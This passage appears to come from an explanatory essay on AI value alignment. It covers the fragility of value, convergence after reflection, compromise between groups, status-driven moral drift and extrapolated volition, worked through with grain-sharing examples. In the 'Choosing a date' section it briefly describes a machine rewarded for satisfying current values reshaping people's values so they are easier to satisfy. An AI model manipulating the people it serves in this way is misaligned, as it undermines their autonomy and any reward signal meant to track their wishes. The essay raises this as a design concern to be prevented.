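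Carlsmith supports the second premise with the example of friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with happiness in a simulated world. Yudkowsky considers both terrible losses. These friends might change their minds after reflection, but Carlsmith calls the idea that most people would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Experience doesn't correct people's values in the way it corrects their false beliefs about the world.

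The choice of starting group wouldn't matter if every good reasoner eventually discovered the same moral truth. But lukstafi writes in *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* that Carlsmith finds it implausible that all sufficiently intelligent agents would converge on one.

If you took the argument to its limit, you could not trust even your own future self, since a book or a love affair might change your values slightly. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks many humans would create a far better future than a machine that only maximised paperclips, and that people should be wary of judging one another by what they would do with unlimited power.

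### How much a small difference matters

The first premise is doubtful as a general rule. Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples of slightly different values are rather specific. They remove a whole ingredient, such as consciousness or contact with reality. People who care about the same things in different proportions may be much less dangerous to each other.

In the earlier formula for a family's satisfaction, extra grain matters less to either side the more that side has. Families that put weights of 0.49 and 0.51 on themselves would therefore want to keep 49% and 51%, so either could live happily under the other's rule. Now suppose that extra grain never matters less, however much each side has. For a family that puts a weight w on itself and keeps a share k, satisfaction becomes

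wk + (1 − w)(1 − k)

and the same two families want to keep 0% and 100%. Whether small differences are disastrous therefore depends on whether people's idealised values have diminishing returns, and nobody knows that they do.

*I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a post in an online discussion, also challenges the idea of slightly wrong values. It argues that people have no exact "true values" for a machine to miss, because any account of someone's values depends on choices about how to interpret that person. A commenter concluded that a machine should study human values cautiously and avoid applying any model of them beyond the conditions in which people have tested it. That would make small errors less dangerous, but it would also rule out the extreme optimisation that Carlsmith's argument assumes.

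Other commenters argued from ordinary life. One pointed out that almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and that most people care about others for their own sake. Another thought people were mostly selfish but gained from trade anyway. He argued that if everyone with different values were a threat, population growth would be bad for each of us, yet more people bring more inventions and more trade. A third replied that over a very long future, the loss from having a smaller share of the universe might outweigh the gain from faster growth now. These examples are good evidence that people with different values can live together, but nobody in them has unlimited power.

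### Gains from compromise

People can also bargain instead of gambling on who gains control. Suppose two groups have equal chances of winning all the land in a region, and each values having all of it at 100 and none at 0. If the value of land rises in proportion to its area, the gamble is worth 50 to each group on average, the same as splitting the land equally. If fighting would ruin a fifth of the land, the gamble is worth only 40. If each additional piece of land is worth less than the last, splitting the land is better even when fighting destroys nothing. For example, if value rises with the square root of area, half the land is worth about 71, compared with 50 for the gamble.

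The groups gain even more if they want different things. If one wants forest and the other coast, each might get nearly everything it cares about. A dispute about whether anyone may own slaves is harder to settle, because a group that objects to slavery everywhere gains little from having its own half of the land.

Compromise reduces the harm from disagreement, but the starting group still matters. A group with a 1% chance of winning has much less to bargain with than one with a 50% chance, and a group with no power may get nothing. Carlsmith suggests that part of the problem is about the balance of power, since people today live together without trusting anyone to rule the universe. But he notes that a balance of power protects only those who have enough power to defend themselves or whose interests the powerful care about.

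### What people might endorse on reflection

Even if everyone's values converged, the result might be terrible. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, summarises this worry as "Morality is scary" in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025). He thinks human morality often results from status games, in which people compete for their group's respect, and that these games amplify random aspects of what people value.

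Suppose families in the first grain society win respect by giving more than their neighbours. They now keep 20% of their grain, and each year they all keep two percentage points less as they try to outdo one another. After ten years they keep nothing, and anyone who proposes keeping a little looks greedy. They all agree on a rule that breaks the one principle the four societies originally shared, and more years of the same discussion might not correct it.

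This directly challenges the fourth step of extrapolation. Yudkowsky includes social interaction partly because he thinks it can make people kinder, but Dai fears it can make them worse. Yudkowsky would let the machine ignore social pressures that people would not want it to extrapolate. That helps with pressures people are ashamed of, but someone who competes to have the purest faith may want to become purer still, and so may want the machine to extrapolate that pressure.

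Dai argues that a solution would require at least a breakthrough in understanding how people should reflect on philosophical questions, convincing enough that everyone accepts it. He adds that people avoid discussing the role of status in morality because admitting to it lowers their status. Spreading power more widely may not help either. According to a comment on *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, the average person may be no more likely to care about such problems than the head of an AI company.

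*Aligned with who* describes a 2023 survey of 1,000 Americans by elandgre, Beth Barnes and Marius Hobbhahn, who concluded that people may be open to AI systems that follow procedures for finding better values. But accepting a procedure is easier than accepting its results. Some of the debunking arguments that Dale and Saad discuss might suggest that, after reflection, people would give up their special concern for their own children. If an AI system reported this, many parents would conclude, perhaps correctly, that the procedure was broken.

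### Choosing a date

A machine that keeps learning people's values can also change them. Suppose it makes every grain society keep 52.5%, and each generation grows up favouring a share halfway between its parents' view and the current practice. The average share favoured per person then rises from 32.5% to 42.5%, 47.5% and 50% over three generations. Each new survey seems to confirm that 52.5% was a good choice, but support for 70% would have grown in the same way if the machine had imposed that instead.

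A machine rewarded for satisfying people's current values would have an incentive to make those values easier to satisfy. The designer could remove this incentive by fixing a date and having the machine serve the values people held then, because nothing it did afterwards could change them.

However, a fixed date also preserves that day's mistakes. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks building a machine to promote glorious death in battle. Yudkowsky considers how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Many would have hated the abolition of slavery, and he thinks even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. Our descendants may find some of our customs just as bad. This is also a problem for the Last Judge, who might reject a good future because it looked shocking.

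Letting the machine follow whatever people come to believe is no safer. Arbital points out that a designer can't just ask it to predict human values a thousand years from now, because its actions would affect those values. If it did nothing, people might damage their minds in the meantime. A piece in Forethought's newsletter argues for AI systems that revise their values through careful philosophical reasoning, instead of locking in some version of current human values. Such systems could correct our errors, but someone would still have to decide what counts as careful reasoning.

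Extrapolation is a middle option. The machine starts with the values of people alive on a fixed date, then predicts how those values would change if the people learned more facts, considered more arguments and understood themselves better. It ignores changes caused by its own pressure. In the grain example, it could accept that the last society would want a smaller share after learning that canals had made its harvests reliable, but ignore a change that came only from years of living under the machine's rule. In practice these two kinds of change would be hard to separate, because people often learn new facts and adopt new customs at the same time.

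The starting date would still matter unless people from different periods reached the same values after reflection. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay reported that even Yudkowsky thinks ancient Athenians might not share our values after reflection. If so, a machine that started from the values of people in 1800 could end up with values that conflict with ours, however well it extrapolated their wishes. Starting from people alive today could likewise produce values that conflict with those of people in 2200.
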